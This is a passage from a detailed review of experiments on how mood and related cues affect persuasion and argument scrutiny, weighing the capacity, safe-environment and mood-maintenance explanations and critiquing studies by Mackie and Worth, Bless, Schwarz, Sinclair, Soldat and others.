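Worth and Mackie found some evidence for the trade-off in two studies that varied the speaker's expertise separately from the strength of the arguments. Happy readers tended to rely more on expertise than readers in a neutral mood did, but the effect was small and only marginally significant. Mackie and Worth made a stronger claim in the abstract of their 1989 article, where they contrasted happy readers who had unlimited time and weighed the arguments with people "relying on persuasion heuristics", meaning simple rules such as trusting experts.

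Schwarz and colleagues offer two reasons why expertise might have had such a weak effect. Readers saw a short description of the speaker before eight or nine arguments, and may have forgotten it by the end. In one study, they judged the speaker's expertise more by the strength of the arguments than by the description. The instructions also asked readers to notice how delegates represent their constituents' views at conferences, which could have led them to judge the speaker's style of presentation instead of expertise. Both reasons could plausibly explain why an effect was hidden, but they are not evidence that there was one.

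The expertise and donation results could both be right. In the donation experiment, people heard only one argument, so unhappy people who wanted to judge carefully had good reason to look at the list too. A message with eight or nine arguments gives a careful reader enough to judge by, but a happy reader may find it so complicated that they want a simple rule. On this account, adding arguments should make cues matter less to unhappy people and more to happy ones. Schwarz and colleagues propose testing this by varying the number of arguments and the cue in the same experiment. The comparison groups also differed. Worth and Mackie compared happy people with people in a neutral mood, while the donation experiment compared them with unhappy people.

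In *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, Ziegler and Diehl gave happy people a better opportunity to use cues. They asked 137 students in Tübingen to describe a happy or sad event, then to read about a city planner who supported a tunnel under Antwerp harbour. When the city overpaid him a bonus, he either reported the mistake or refused to return the money. A poll showed that either 67% or 34% of the city's population agreed with him about the tunnel. The students then read either four strong arguments (one promised residents 70% less traffic noise) or four weak ones (one promised a 2% reduction in exhaust fumes).

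An honest planner with public support gives a reader two reasons to agree without considering the arguments, and a dishonest one without it gives two reasons not to. If happy people rely more on cues, his honesty and support should have swayed them more than they swayed unhappy people. The following effects on agreement, measured from 1 to 7, come from averaging Ziegler and Diehl's group results with equal weight:

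| Change in agreement when... | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| the arguments are strong instead of weak | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| most people support the tunnel instead of a minority | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| the planner is honest instead of dishonest | 0.2 | −0.2 |

None of these effects differed significantly between the moods. Ziegler and Diehl conclude that happy people may not use a speaker's characteristics as cues any more than unhappy people do, though they leave open that happy people might rely more on other kinds of cues.

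Overall, argument strength also mattered as much to happy students as to unhappy ones, contrary to what the fee experiments would suggest. It mattered more when the information about the planner clashed with the reader's mood. Happy students' responses to strong and weak arguments differed by 1.3 points when only a minority supported the tunnel, and by almost nothing when a majority did. For unhappy students, the difference was 0.9 points when a majority supported it and a statistically unreliable 0.5 when a minority did. The planner's honesty had a similar effect. The difference was about 1 point when happy students read about a dishonest planner or unhappy students read about an honest one, and about 0.3 points otherwise.

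Ziegler and Diehl's explanation is that happy people expect to hear good things, unhappy people expect to hear bad things, and both read more carefully when surprised. If so, the facts about the planner affected whether students weighed his arguments, instead of substituting for them.

The support for this explanation is fairly thin. Each of the 16 groups had only about eight students, and the two patterns in agreement were only just significant at the usual 5% level. The corresponding patterns in the listed thoughts narrowly missed significance. The small groups also make it hard to rule out that happy people rely somewhat more on cues. When both cues pointed the same way, the favourable pair raised agreement by 0.6 points among happy students and 0.3 among unhappy ones, a difference far too small to interpret with so few people. The experiment also had no neutral-mood group, so it does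 not directly contradict Worth and Mackie.

### The mood itself as a cue

Happy people might also use their own mood as a cue. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that happy students in the fee experiments may have done so, which could explain why they moved towards supporting the fee rise despite listing mostly unfavourable thoughts.

Gorn, Goldberg and Basu found this kind of misattribution in an experiment with a consumer product. Pleasant or unpleasant music affected how participants rated the product, but not when the researchers had first asked them to evaluate the music.

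The experiment that separated hearing from judging gives less support to the idea that a good mood while judging raises approval. Averaged over strong and weak arguments, happy students' approval of the fee rise was about half a point higher than unhappy students' in both the original fee experiment and the groups whose mood had time to fade. If mood while judging had caused this difference, it should have disappeared in those groups, whose mood was present only during the tape. Students who became happy just before judging also approved of the fee rise less after weak arguments (1.6) than unhappy students did (2.3). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people consult their feelings only when they have no earlier judgment to recall, which would fit this last result.

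Albarracín and Kumkale, in *Affect as Information in Persuasion* (2003), tested when people use an irrelevant feeling as a cue. They argue that people must first notice the feeling and then fail to dismiss it as irrelevant. People who are hardly thinking may not notice it, and those who are thinking hard may notice it but discount it. Mood should therefore influence opinions most when people think a moderate amount.

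In Experiment 1, 162 students wrote to a friend about an experience that had made them very happy or very angry, and then drank either Coke or bitter tonic water. They read a newsletter with strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Some of them had to read it while a loud recorded conversation played. Some believed they would have to take the exams themselves, and others that only future students would. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 164 students and arguments against the exams, which most students already disliked. The table shows how much more the students in a good mood agreed with the newsletter than those in a bad mood, on a scale from −5 to 5:

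| Reading conditions | Level of thought | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, exams affect the reader | High | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Quiet, exams do not affect the reader | Moderate | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Noisy, exams affect the reader | Moderate | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Noisy, exams do not affect the reader | Low | −0.7 | −0.3 |

A good mood increased agreement at moderate levels of thought, whichever side the newsletter took. It had no reliable effect at low levels. At high levels, it significantly reduced agreement in Experiment 1, perhaps because students overcorrected for their mood, but had no reliable effect in Experiment 2. The overall pattern was clear in Experiment 1 but just missed significance in Experiment 2. In a further experiment with 80 students and three levels of distraction, mood had an effect only at the middle level.

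Experiment 3 tested the two steps more directly, using 140 students who were not personally affected by the exams. The researchers told half of them to notice their feelings as they read and to separate their mood from their reaction to the newsletter. Among students who read in quiet, this instruction removed a 1.3-point effect of mood. Among distracted students, it produced a 1.5-point effect where there had been almost none. The distracted students reported noticing their feelings more after the instruction, but not discounting them more. These opposite effects are good evidence for the model, because the theory that people use their mood whenever they think little would not predict them.

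In these experiments, a good mood raised overall agreement, but the arguments still had an effect. In Experiment 1, strong arguments increased agreement by 1.4 and 1.2 points in the two moderate conditions, about as much as a good mood did. A mood cue could therefore explain only part of the fee results.

The attitude questions may have exaggerated the influence of mood, because four of the six scales asked about feelings, such as whether voting for the exams would make the student happy or angry, or improve her mood. But students also cast what they thought was an anonymous ballot, and the votes followed the predicted pattern in both experiments, so the wording can't account for the whole effect. The bad mood was anger, whereas most of the other studies compared happy people with sad or mildly dejected ones. Albarracín and Kumkale chose anger because earlier research had found that it affects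 thinking in much the same way as happiness does, so their results may not carry over to sadness.

Petty and colleagues reported a different pattern in 1993. In their two experiments, one about foster care and one about a brand of pen, a good mood made attitudes more favourable regardless of how motivated people were to think. Mood seemed to affect attitudes directly in people who thought little, and by prompting more favourable thoughts in people who thought more. Albarracín and Kumkale reply that students cared so little about either topic that all of them were probably thinking a moderate amount. They may be right, but they classified those conditions after seeing the results, and a theory about moderate thought is hard to test unless researchers can say in advance how much thought is moderate.

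## The reading-time experiments and the capacity explanation

We still need to explain why argument strength matters less to happy people, whatever else they judge by. If the capacity explanation is right, giving happy readers more time should make argument strength matter as much to them as to other readers.

Worth and Mackie's 1987 experiment produced the effect that needed explaining, but did not test this prediction. People in a good mood or in their ordinary mood read nine strong or weak arguments, and argument strength influenced the happy readers' attitudes less. In 1989, Mackie and Worth reported two further experiments in which they also varied the reading time. The two experiments used different topics and different methods of putting people in a good mood, and both messages argued for something that readers were inclined to oppose.

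The message appeared on a computer screen. As Schwarz and colleagues describe the procedure, half of the readers learned that it would stay there just long enough to read once. The others knew they could look at it for as long as they wanted before going on to the questions.

With limited time, strong arguments persuaded neutral readers more than weak ones did, while happy readers responded to both alike. With unlimited time, happy readers kept the message on the screen longer than neutral readers and distinguished between strong and weak arguments about as well as neutral readers did. Their agreement also followed their thoughts about the content about as closely as neutral readers' agreement did. Both experiments produced this pattern, so it does not depend on one topic or one way of cheering people up.

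### From longer reading to a lack of capacity

Mackie and Worth concluded that a good mood reduces the capacity to process a message. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When happy readers could choose, they spent more time on the message than neutral readers did.
2. People who choose to spend more time on a message are motivated to think about it.
3. Happy readers with limited time were just as motivated, since they differed only in how long they had.
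4. They still failed to distinguish between strong and weak arguments, so they must have lacked capacity, and extra time made up for it.

The time readers spend on a message is an imperfect sign of motivation, because a happy reader may be daydreaming. However, argument strength began to affect happy readers when they had more time, so they probably spent some of it on the arguments. It is less clear that they were motivated from the start, since a reader who skims the message and then rereads it because it is still on the screen will also take longer than someone who read it properly the first time.

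The assumption that the two groups differed only in reading time is more doubtful. As Schwarz and colleagues point out, the offer of unlimited time may have worked like the instruction to evaluate the arguments in the student-fee study, while readers given just enough time for one reading may have inferred that they didn't need to be careful. Happy readers might then have improved with unlimited time because it gave them a reason to be careful.

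This reply explains why discrimination returned, but it does not easily explain the reading times. Neutral readers received the same offer, so if the offer merely made happy readers as careful as neutral ones, the two groups should have needed about the same time. The happy readers took longer, as one would expect of people doing the same work with less attention to spare. Explaining this by motivation alone requires an extra assumption, such as a careless first reading followed by a second one. The longer reading times are therefore better evidence for the capacity explanation than the return of discrimination is.

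An experimenter could separate the two effects of unlimited time by leaving the message on the screen for a long fixed period without inviting anyone to take their time. Happy readers would then have extra time without a hint that they should use it. Schwarz and colleagues call for research of this general kind, which changes capacity without also changing motivation.

### Instructions as evidence against a shortage

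The fixed-speed tape in the student-fee study does not fully rule out a role for extra time. Schwarz and colleagues concede that happy students told to attend to the arguments may have thought for longer after the tape ended, before they gave their opinions, and that there are no data on this. The other study has a related ambiguity, because extra time may have worked as an instruction.

Innes and Ahrens found that preparing to introduce ideas removed the effect of an elated mood, but preparing an appraisal did not. This is a further complication, because neither instruction should have helped much if happy people simply lacked capacity, and both should have helped if they only needed a reason to make an effort.

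Innes and Ahrens suggest elsewhere that the effect of a good mood depends on whether the reader's goal suits it. Instructions that call for creative, uncritical reactions suit a good mood and may lead to very different results from other instructions. Introducing ideas for discussion is arguably more creative and less critical than appraisal. On this reading, elated people had enough capacity to take in the quality of the arguments and used it when the task suited their mood. This plausibly explains an otherwise puzzling result, though readers were free to spend longer on the message under one instruction than under the other. Innes and Ahrens also accept that a good mood can affect both capacity and motivation.

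### Familiar stories and a second task

A more direct way to test for a shortage of attention is to give people two tasks at once. Bless, Clore and colleagues (1996) did this in *Mood and the Use of Scripts*, using stories about everyday activities. A script here is a person's general knowledge of how such an activity usually goes. Someone who hears that a couple went out for dinner can assume that they ordered, ate and paid.

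People who rely on a script tend to "remember" typical events that a story never mentioned. In Experiment 1, 82 students in Illinois heard a restaurant story and were later asked which of 30 items it had included. Happy students wrongly recognised 58% of the typical items that had not been in the story, and sad students 45%. Mood made no difference to unusual or unrelated items, which nobody could reconstruct from a script. Students correctly recognised 84% of the unusual items and 93% of the unrelated ones, so the happy students had evidently been listening. But these scores were so high that the test may have been too easy to reveal a lack of attention.

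In Experiment 2, which was harder, 61 students in Heidelberg watched happy, neutral or sad film clips. They then listened to stories about a tram ride and a call from a telephone booth while working on the d2 test, a standard test of concentration. The test consists of rows of the letters d and p, each with one to four dashes, and students had to mark every d with two dashes. They had already done the test twice by itself, once before any film and once after the first clip.

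Experiment 3 repeated the procedure with 80 happy or sad students and added a longer version of the stories with many more unusual details. These were the d2 results, where higher numbers are better and only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| d2 test | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Alone (gain since first attempt) | 20.7 | 19.9 | 17.6 |
| During the stories | 376.8 | 336.8 | 322.9 |
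| **Experiment 3** | | | |
| Alone (gain since first attempt) | 16.9 | – | 13.2 |
| During stories with few unusual details | 371.4 | – | 316.1 |
| During stories with many unusual details (adjusted for length) | 269.3 | – | 277.8 |

Happy students did better than the others on the letter task while listening to the ordinary stories. If a good mood had used up attention, they should have had less left for the letters. Bless and colleagues conclude that relying on a script made the stories easier to follow, and that happy students put the attention they saved into the letters. When the stories contained many unusual details, the script saved them less attention and their advantage disappeared.

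A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that the happy mood did use up attention, but that the script freed up even more. Bless and colleagues considered this possibility. It implies that happy people should do worse on the d2 test when there is no story, and therefore no script to help them, but neither experiment found this. Happy students should also have done worse when the stories were full of unusual details. They scored slightly lower than sad students in that condition, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

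Happy students in Experiment 2 recognised fewer of the unusual events in the stories than sad students did (67% against 76%), but they also wrongly accepted fewer unusual events that had not been there (9% against 16%). The gap between correct and false recognitions was therefore almost the same, at 58 percentage points for happy students and 60 for sad ones. Happy students' lower recognition rate seems to reflect a greater reluctance to accept anything that did not fit the script, rather than inattention or a noticeably worse memory for the stories.

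These experiments make a large, general shortage of attention in happy people very unlikely, but they are less decisive about a small one. Marking letters is a simple task that might not reveal a mild deficit, and each group in Experiment 3 had only about 20 people. Sadness may also take up attention, so happy people could match sad ones and still have less to spare than usual. Only Experiment 2 had a neutral group, and it did not include the stories with many unusual details. Participants also never had to evaluate an argument against their own opinion, and a script for a tram ride would not help them do that.

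Bless and colleagues think their results count equally against the idea that happy people are generally unwilling to think. On their view, a good mood signals that the situation is unproblematic, so people feel confident relying on what they already know. This often saves effort, but saving effort is not why people do it. They argue that this could also explain why happy readers in the 1987 persuasion experiment rated argument quality as accurately as neutral readers did. The happy readers may have formed their attitudes from general knowledge, then turned to the details when asked about quality. This account keeps the safe-environment explanation's claim about what a good mood signals but drops the assumption that happy people make less effort overall.

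### Later studies of mood and attention

Later research has mostly tested the premise of the capacity explanation without using persuasive messages. Much of it concerns working memory, the ability to briefly hold and use information, and the results vary. According to *Mood Induction in Children*, Martin and Kerns found that a good mood could reduce working-memory storage. They suggested that a good mood activates more items in memory, which makes it harder to concentrate on particular ones. This is close to the mechanism Mackie and Worth had in mind.

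Other experiments found no such loss. Qiu, Shui and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Affective States on Working Memory Capacity of Biological Movements*, asked people to remember between two and five movements of living things. Those in a negative state remembered fewer, while happy people did as well as neutral ones. If this result holds more widely, bad moods are more likely than good ones to reduce capacity. But the unhappy listeners in the student-fee study were the ones who weighed the arguments, which suggests that people can scrutinize arguments despite a modest loss of capacity.

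In *Affective Influences on Evaluative Processing*, Herr, Page and colleagues (2012) measured how quickly people made judgments. Negative judgments usually take longer than positive ones and seem to require more effort. Positive feelings reduced or removed this difference, and Herr and colleagues interpret the change as a sign of more efficient thinking.

Evidence from the d2 test does not fully support Bless and colleagues. *Executive Function and Mood* describes one study in which people with more positive feelings scored worse on the test, and another that found no relationship between positive feelings and any of several tests of mental control. The first result is an association, so it does not establish that feeling good lowered scores.

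*The effects of happiness and hope on executive functions* (Lautenbach, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 19 results that found no overall effect of positive emotions on working memory or the ability to suppress a response or switch between tasks. Only four of the experiments measured working memory. Two of these found no effect, one found an improvement and one found a decline, and Lautenbach criticises all four for using too few trials. The average is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. In Lautenbach's experiment with 27 sports students, false praise for their performance on a balance board made them happier, and they then switched between tasks more efficiently than in a neutral condition.

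In *Affective Ingredients*, a review of how feelings affect thinking, Gasper and Spencer (2018) conclude that research has cast "substantial doubt" on the capacity explanation. They cite several studies in which positive feelings did not reduce capacity and may have increased it. They also argue that a simple shortage of capacity could not explain why the same mood encourages careful thought in some situations and discourages it in others. This is a good objection to treating capacity as the whole explanation, but a mild shortage could still contribute in some situations.

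Schwarz and colleagues concluded only that any shortage of attention caused by an elated mood was unlikely to be very severe. A mild shortage would matter most when a task takes all of a person's attention, as when people have time to read eight unfamiliar arguments against their own view only once. Doing arithmetic made unhappy listeners in the student-fee study respond like happy ones, but arithmetic probably takes far more attention than being in a good mood does. Happy readers who had to hurry missed the difference between good and bad arguments, while those who could take as long as they liked noticed it. This finding is more secure than its explanation. The unhurried readers may have needed the extra time, or they may have taken the offer of it as a request to read carefully.

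## The weather survey, coloured paper and the safe-environment explanation

According to the safe-environment explanation, happy readers who respond alike to strong and weak arguments have enough attention to tell them apart but see no reason to use it. Researchers can test this by discrediting a good mood as a sign of safety, or by supplying another sign of safety that doesn't change people's mood.

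### From feelings to careful reading

Norbert Schwarz sets out the reasoning most fully in a later chapter, *Situated Cognition and the Wisdom of Feelings* (2002). If a mood is a rough summary of how things are going, it can guide thinking, because people think in order to act and adjust their thinking to their situation. Someone trying to get out of a bad situation has to examine its details, find the cause and consider what each possible action would lead to. She will also be wary of rules of thumb, because a mistake is riskier then than when all is well.

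A person's mood can affect how carefully she reads a message, even if the message has nothing to do with what caused the mood. As with judgments of life satisfaction, the effect should stop once she attributes the mood to something irrelevant, such as the weather.

In 1991, Schwarz and Herbert Bless published an earlier version of the theory, which suggested that happy people were unable or unwilling to think analytically. Schwarz has since dropped this claim. In the revised version, a good mood does not call for analysis, but happy people will analyse a message if their task or goals require it. This fits the student-fee experiments, where telling happy students to attend to the arguments made their opinions depend on how strong the arguments were.

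The revision also predicts that happy people's relaxed style is easy to override, while the careful style that comes with a bad mood is hard to override because ignoring a sign of trouble is dangerous. The fee experiments support only the prediction about happy people. Arithmetic did stop unhappy students from using the arguments, but it kept them busy rather than convincing them that they could relax.

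The revised theory is more plausible than the old one but harder to refute. If happy people scrutinise a message, one can say that something about the task called for scrutiny, and if they do not, one can say that nothing did. Schwarz accepts that a proper test has to change how informative the feeling seems, and that many findings about mood and thinking are ambiguous because the experimenters did not do this.

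### Reminding students of the weather

Sinclair, Mark and Clore (1994) carried out such a test in *Mood-Related Persuasion Depends on (Mis)Attributions*. They asked students on pleasant or unpleasant days to take part in a survey about higher education. Schwarz describes these as sunny or cloudy days in early spring. The students heard strong or weak arguments for requiring everyone to pass comprehensive exams before graduating, then gave their opinion of the idea. The researchers drew some students' attention to the weather as a source of their mood, as Schwarz and Clore had done in 1983.

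Students reported better moods on pleasant days. Among those who got no reminder, argument strength affected attitudes on unpleasant days but not on pleasant ones, and this interaction was statistically significant. Among those who got the reminder, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and the weather made no difference.

The safe-environment explanation predicts this result. Under the capacity and mood-maintenance explanations, a remark about the weather should have made little difference.

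The result also helps show whether a good mood reduces scrutiny or a bad mood increases it, which the fee experiments left open. In the weather survey, students in a good mood responded to argument strength only when given the reminder, while students in a bad mood responded to argument strength with or without it. If a bad mood had been the only reason those students were careful, the reminder should have made them less careful by discrediting that mood. The simplest reading is that students normally weigh arguments about exams and sunny weather stopped them from doing so.

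However, the reminder might have made everyone more careful for some other reason. A student who hears that the weather can affect her mood may watch her own reactions more closely, or may guess that the survey is about bias. The extra care would make the most difference to the sunny-day students, because the others were already paying attention to the arguments. Sinclair and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder. A third group, given a remark of similar length unrelated to mood, would have helped separate the two explanations.

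The researchers also could not assign students to sunny or cloudy days. Students who stop to answer a survey on the first fine day of spring may differ from those who stop on a cloudy day, or may be in more of a hurry to leave. Such differences could explain why students surveyed on sunny days ignored the quality of the arguments, but they do not easily explain why mentioning the weather changed this.

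A more awkward problem is that the reminder affected different people in the two studies. In the 1983 telephone survey, asking about the weather changed answers only among students in a bad mood. Schwarz later explained this by saying that tracing a feeling to its source takes analytic thought, which bad moods encourage and good moods do not. On that account, the happy students in the 1994 study should have been the least likely to benefit from a reminder, yet only their responses changed. Perhaps the 1994 wording was more explicit and left them less to work out. But the theory would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict whom a reminder will affect.

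Even if the reminder did work by discrediting the mood, people may not have taken the mood as a sign of safety. They may also use a mood to judge other things, such as whether they have done enough. Leonard Martin and colleagues (1993) asked happy and sad participants to list birds. Happy people stopped sooner than sad ones when told to stop once they were satisfied with what they had done, but went on for longer when told to stop once they no longer enjoyed the task. A happy student hearing about exams might likewise take her mood to mean that she has thought enough, and a reminder of the weather would discredit this conclusion too. The weather survey is therefore good evidence that happy people treated their mood as information, but weaker evidence about what they took it to mean.

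### Signals that leave mood unchanged

If a good mood reduces scrutiny because it signals safety, other signals of safety should have the same effect, including some that don't involve feelings. Schwarz describes experiments in which Friedman and Förster had seated participants press a palm either up against the underside of a table or down on its top. Pressing up uses the muscles for pulling something closer, while pressing down uses those for pushing it away. The pulling posture led to less systematic thinking, as it should if it signals safety.

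Alexander Soldat looked for such effects in persuasion for his doctoral dissertation, *Colors, Smiles, and Frowns* (2001), which Robert Sinclair supervised. Its three studies used psychology students at the University of Alberta and the same topic as the weather survey.

In Study 1, 87 students read nine strong or nine weak arguments printed on red or blue paper. They believed they were forming an impression of the writer, and that the colours helped the researchers sort the writing samples. In Study 2, 60 students read five arguments aloud, supposedly to practise impromptu speaking, to another student who was working for Soldat. This listener either smiled and looked agreeable or kept a sombre, critical expression. In Study 3, 55 students read the nine arguments on a computer. Before each argument, a photograph of a smiling or frowning face appeared for 13 milliseconds, too briefly for any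 student to report seeing it.

Students rated comprehensive exams from 1 to 9, with higher scores for more favourable attitudes:

| Signal | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Argument discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| Red paper | 6.26 | 5.42 | 0.84 |
| Blue paper | 6.32 | 4.02 | 2.30 |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| Smiling listener | 6.13 | 5.71 | 0.42 |
| Serious listener | 6.42 | 4.95 | 1.47 |
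| **Study 3** | | | |
| Smiling photograph | 5.97 | 4.93 | 1.04 |
| Frowning photograph | 6.63 | 5.08 | 1.55 |

Across the three studies, argument strength made a statistically significant difference with blue paper, a serious listener and a frowning photograph, but not with the more positive signals. Soldat concludes that students who got a positive signal did not think the arguments through.

That claim is too strong, for the same reason as in Bohner's telephone booth study. Students who saw the smiling photograph still distinguished strong from weak arguments by about a point, two-thirds as much as those who saw the frowning one.

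Soldat's main statistical test does not solve this problem. It checked the results against a pattern in which strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones under both signals, but by twice as much under the negative one. Data in which strong arguments had the same advantage under both signals would also score well on this test, because that advantage makes up much of the pattern. The relevant figure is how much larger the advantage was under the negative signal. The difference was 1.5 points in Study 1, 1.1 in Study 2 and 0.5 in Study 3.

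The uncertainty of these figures can be calculated from the averages and the separate tests that Soldat reports for each signal. Only the difference in Study 1 is significant at the usual 5% level, and only just. Combining the three studies gives an average difference of about 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.1. Together, the studies are moderate evidence that the signals affected scrutiny, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and neither of the two studies with faces is convincing by itself.

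The signals also affected different types of argument. Red paper made only the weak arguments more persuasive, while the smiling photographs made only the strong arguments less persuasive. Study 3 had about 14 students per group, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The thoughts that students listed in Study 3 give some further support. After the frowning photographs, students listed about one more favourable than unfavourable thought if the arguments were strong, and 1.4 more unfavourable than favourable ones if they were weak. After the smiling photographs, they listed more unfavourable thoughts in both cases, by 0.6 for strong arguments and 1.9 for weak ones. The gap between strong and weak arguments was thus 2.3 thoughts with frowns and 1.3 with smiles. This difference is in the same direction as the one for attitudes, but again the two gaps are not clearly different. Students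 who saw frowns also recalled more of the arguments (3.9 against 3.1). Soldat treats this difference as significant, but on an ordinary two-sided test its p-value is about 0.09.

### Whether the signals changed anyone's mood

In Study 1, students answered 20 questions about how they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Students with red paper averaged 3.24 and those with blue paper 3.31. In Study 2, students rated how they had felt during the speech from 1 to 7, and averaged 4.42 with the smiling listener and 4.55 with the serious one. Neither difference was significant, and in both studies the students who got the positive signal (red paper or a smiling listener) reported feeling very slightly worse. A hidden improvement in mood is therefore unlikely to have made them less careful. Soldat did not measure mood in Study 3, so only Studies 1 and 2 support the claim that signals work without changing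 mood.

The capacity explanation does not easily fit these results. Red paper is unlikely to fill a reader's mind with pleasant memories, especially if it does not improve her mood. Soldat makes the same argument about faces that nobody consciously saw.

If he is right, some of the experiments on mood may not have tested the effects of mood. Worth and Mackie put people in a good mood by letting them think they had won a dollar in a draw, and other researchers handed out cookies, sweets or notepads. Soldat points out that much of the early work with such gifts did not check whether people felt better. A small piece of luck might signal that all is well without making anyone noticeably happier. This would not count against the safe-environment explanation, but it would mean that researchers had attributed a direct effect of the gift to mood.

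None of Soldat's three studies had a neutral signal for comparison, so they cannot show whether smiles reduced scrutiny or frowns increased it. In a pilot study, 64 students rated the feeling that the coloured paper conveyed, from 1 to 7. Red averaged 5.05. Blue averaged 4.31, which was not reliably different from the midpoint of 4, so blue paper seems to have been a fairly neutral signal rather than a sad one. But two of the pilot's four questions were about how active or energetic the colour seemed, so red may have scored higher partly because it is lively.

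An earlier set of experiments, reported in *Color as an Environmental Processing Cue* (Soldat, Sinclair and Mark, 1997), did include white paper. Students worked on reasoning problems like those in the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate admission. Those with little motivation did worse on red paper than on blue or white, which suggests that red made them less careful rather than that blue made them more careful. Highly motivated students did equally well on all three colours, as one would expect if a good reason to think can override a sign of safety. In a further experiment, students did better on blue paper than on red when the problems were complex, but not when they were simple. Again, colour did not affect mood.

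### Later experiments with coloured exams

The colour effect seemed to carry over to real exams. Sinclair, Soldat and Mark (1998), in *Affective Cues and Processing Strategy*, gave students the same midterm printed on red or blue paper, and those with blue paper did better, especially on difficult questions. This only partly fits the earlier problem-solving results. In the laboratory, a strong reason to concentrate had been enough to remove the effect of colour, and students sitting a midterm usually have such a reason.

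Other teachers then looked for the effect in their own classes, with mixed results. In two experiments, Tal, Akers and Hodge (2008), in *Effect of Paper Color and Question Order on Exam Performance*, found that pastel colours made no difference and that students did worse on strongly blue paper, the reverse of what Sinclair and colleagues had reported. Fordham and Hayes (2009), in *Worth Repeating*, found a significant effect of colour in almost 4,000 accounting quiz scores collected over ten years. But they compared white with pastel yellow, green, blue and pink, while the theory was about the strong contrast between red and blue.

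The closest check is *The Red Effect, Anxiety, and Exam Performance* by Smajic, Merritt and colleagues (2014). In two studies, they randomly assigned students to exam colours and found no significant effect on performance or feelings. Colour also had no special effect on difficult items, where blue paper had helped most in 1998. Smajic and colleagues suggest that colour may account for only 2 to 4% of the variation in exam scores.

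Elliot and colleagues tested a different idea from Soldat's, that red makes students anxious. In a well-known series of experiments, they reported that a glimpse of red before or during a test lowered scores by between half a standard deviation and more than a whole one. In one experiment, the red was just a participant number in the corner of each page. Gnambs (2020) later reviewed this research in a meta-analysis titled *Limited evidence for the effect of red color on cognitive performance*.

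Soldat argues that people do worse on red paper because red is cheerful and they relax, while researchers who link red with anxiety argue that people do worse because red is worrying. But if the safe-environment explanation is right, a worrying colour should make people more careful. So even if students reliably did worse on red exams, this would not show that a sign of safety was responsible.

Such experiments also have more basic problems. According to the 2015 review *Color and psychological functioning*, researchers on colour have often used samples that were too small and failed to control properties other than the one they were studying. Sheets of red and blue paper can differ in lightness and intensity as well as hue, and any of these might affect the results.

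These later studies mostly concern exams, where students already want to do well, so they do not directly contradict the finding that red paper reduced argument discrimination. But they give little reason to trust it. Schwarz's 2010 review uses the coloured-paper result to illustrate how powerful such signals can be. The result should carry much less weight than that, because it rests on one persuasion experiment that just reached significance, and related effects have a poor record.

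### Happy faces and a warm tone

Smiles have a clearer meaning than colours, and they come from the speaker. In *Happy Faces Elicit Heuristic Processing in a Televised Impression Formation Task*, Ottati, Terkildsen and Hubbard (1997) showed people a videotape of someone making a series of statements with a happy, neutral or angry face. Viewers could use the statements to quickly fit the speaker to a stereotype, or consider each statement individually.

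According to Soldat, viewers with little motivation relied more on the stereotype when the speaker looked happy and considered the statements individually when the speaker looked neutral. Highly motivated viewers considered the statements individually regardless of the speaker's expression. The faces did not change viewers' own feelings. Because the experiment included a neutral face, it gives better evidence than Soldat's studies that a happy expression makes viewers less careful than usual.

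The angry face fits the safe-environment explanation less well. An angry speaker is a clear sign of trouble and should have produced the most careful thinking, but viewers' thinking fell between the other two patterns. Soldat suggests that anger may be so arousing that it interferes with careful thought. This is possible, but the explanation was added after the result.

Schwarz cites the experiment as evidence that people scrutinise a message less when the speaker smiles. But viewers were judging the speaker rather than the merits of a proposal, and the experiment measured their use of a stereotype, not how well they told strong arguments from weak ones. Someone who forms a quick impression of a person might still notice a bad argument.

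These studies are more relevant to a warm tone than the mood experiments are. Friendly wording may not change a reader's mood, particularly if she is reading a few paragraphs to get something done. But if people take a smile as a sign that all is well, they might take friendly wording the same way and check the content less, without feeling any happier. A researcher who found no change in mood would therefore still need to measure argument discrimination before concluding that the tone was harmless. The same would apply to a chatbot's friendly wording, though neither Soldat nor Ottati and colleagues varied wording.

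People might also find a warm tone harder to discount than a sunny day. The weather has nothing to do with an argument about exams, so people discount it once they are reminded of it. Friendliness comes from the speaker, so listeners would discount it only if they thought the speaker was friendly to everyone, whatever the situation. Soldat expected that pointing out the paper's colour would remove its effect, as pointing out the weather had, but he did not test this for paper or for faces.

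Some evidence suggests that people discount a smile without being prompted when they can see it. In an experiment Schwarz describes, Zajonc showed people smiling or frowning faces just before unfamiliar Chinese characters. People guessed more pleasant meanings for the characters that followed a smile, but only when the face had appeared too briefly to notice. When they could see the faces, they apparently recognised where their reaction came from and set it aside. Yet the listener in Soldat's second study and the speaker on Ottati's videotape were in full view. Perhaps people correct for a visible smile when they judge how much they like something, but not when they decide, without deliberating, how carefully to think.

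A smile can signal approval as well as safety. The students in Soldat's second study were speaking, and a smiling, agreeable listener may seem to approve of what she hears. A critical expression may make a speaker wonder what is wrong with the arguments. This social feedback could produce the same results without any general judgment about whether the situation is safe. Friendly wording raises the same difficulty because it often includes approval, so an experimenter would have to separate friendliness from approval.

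The timing of the signal may also matter. Petty had people read strong or weak arguments and then either nod or shake their heads, in what they took to be an unrelated study of headphones. The strength of the arguments affected attitudes more among people who nodded, apparently because nodding made them more confident in the thoughts they already had. Similarly, Bless, Mackie and Schwarz had found that students who became happy after hearing a message discriminated more between strong and weak arguments than students who became unhappy. Soldat therefore proposed that a positive signal reduces scrutiny if it arrives while people are taking in the arguments, but strengthens the opinion they have already formed if it arrives afterwards, so a friendly opening and a friendly closing line could have opposite effects. He had designed an experiment to test this, in which the listener would smile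 or frown either while students first read the arguments aloud or only after they had written a speech of their own.

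## Experiments in which happy readers scrutinised more, and the mood-maintenance explanation

According to the mood-maintenance explanation, happy people skip arguments to avoid spoiling their mood. If so, they should give a pleasant message their full attention, perhaps more than other people do.

### Isen's experiments on what happy people choose to do

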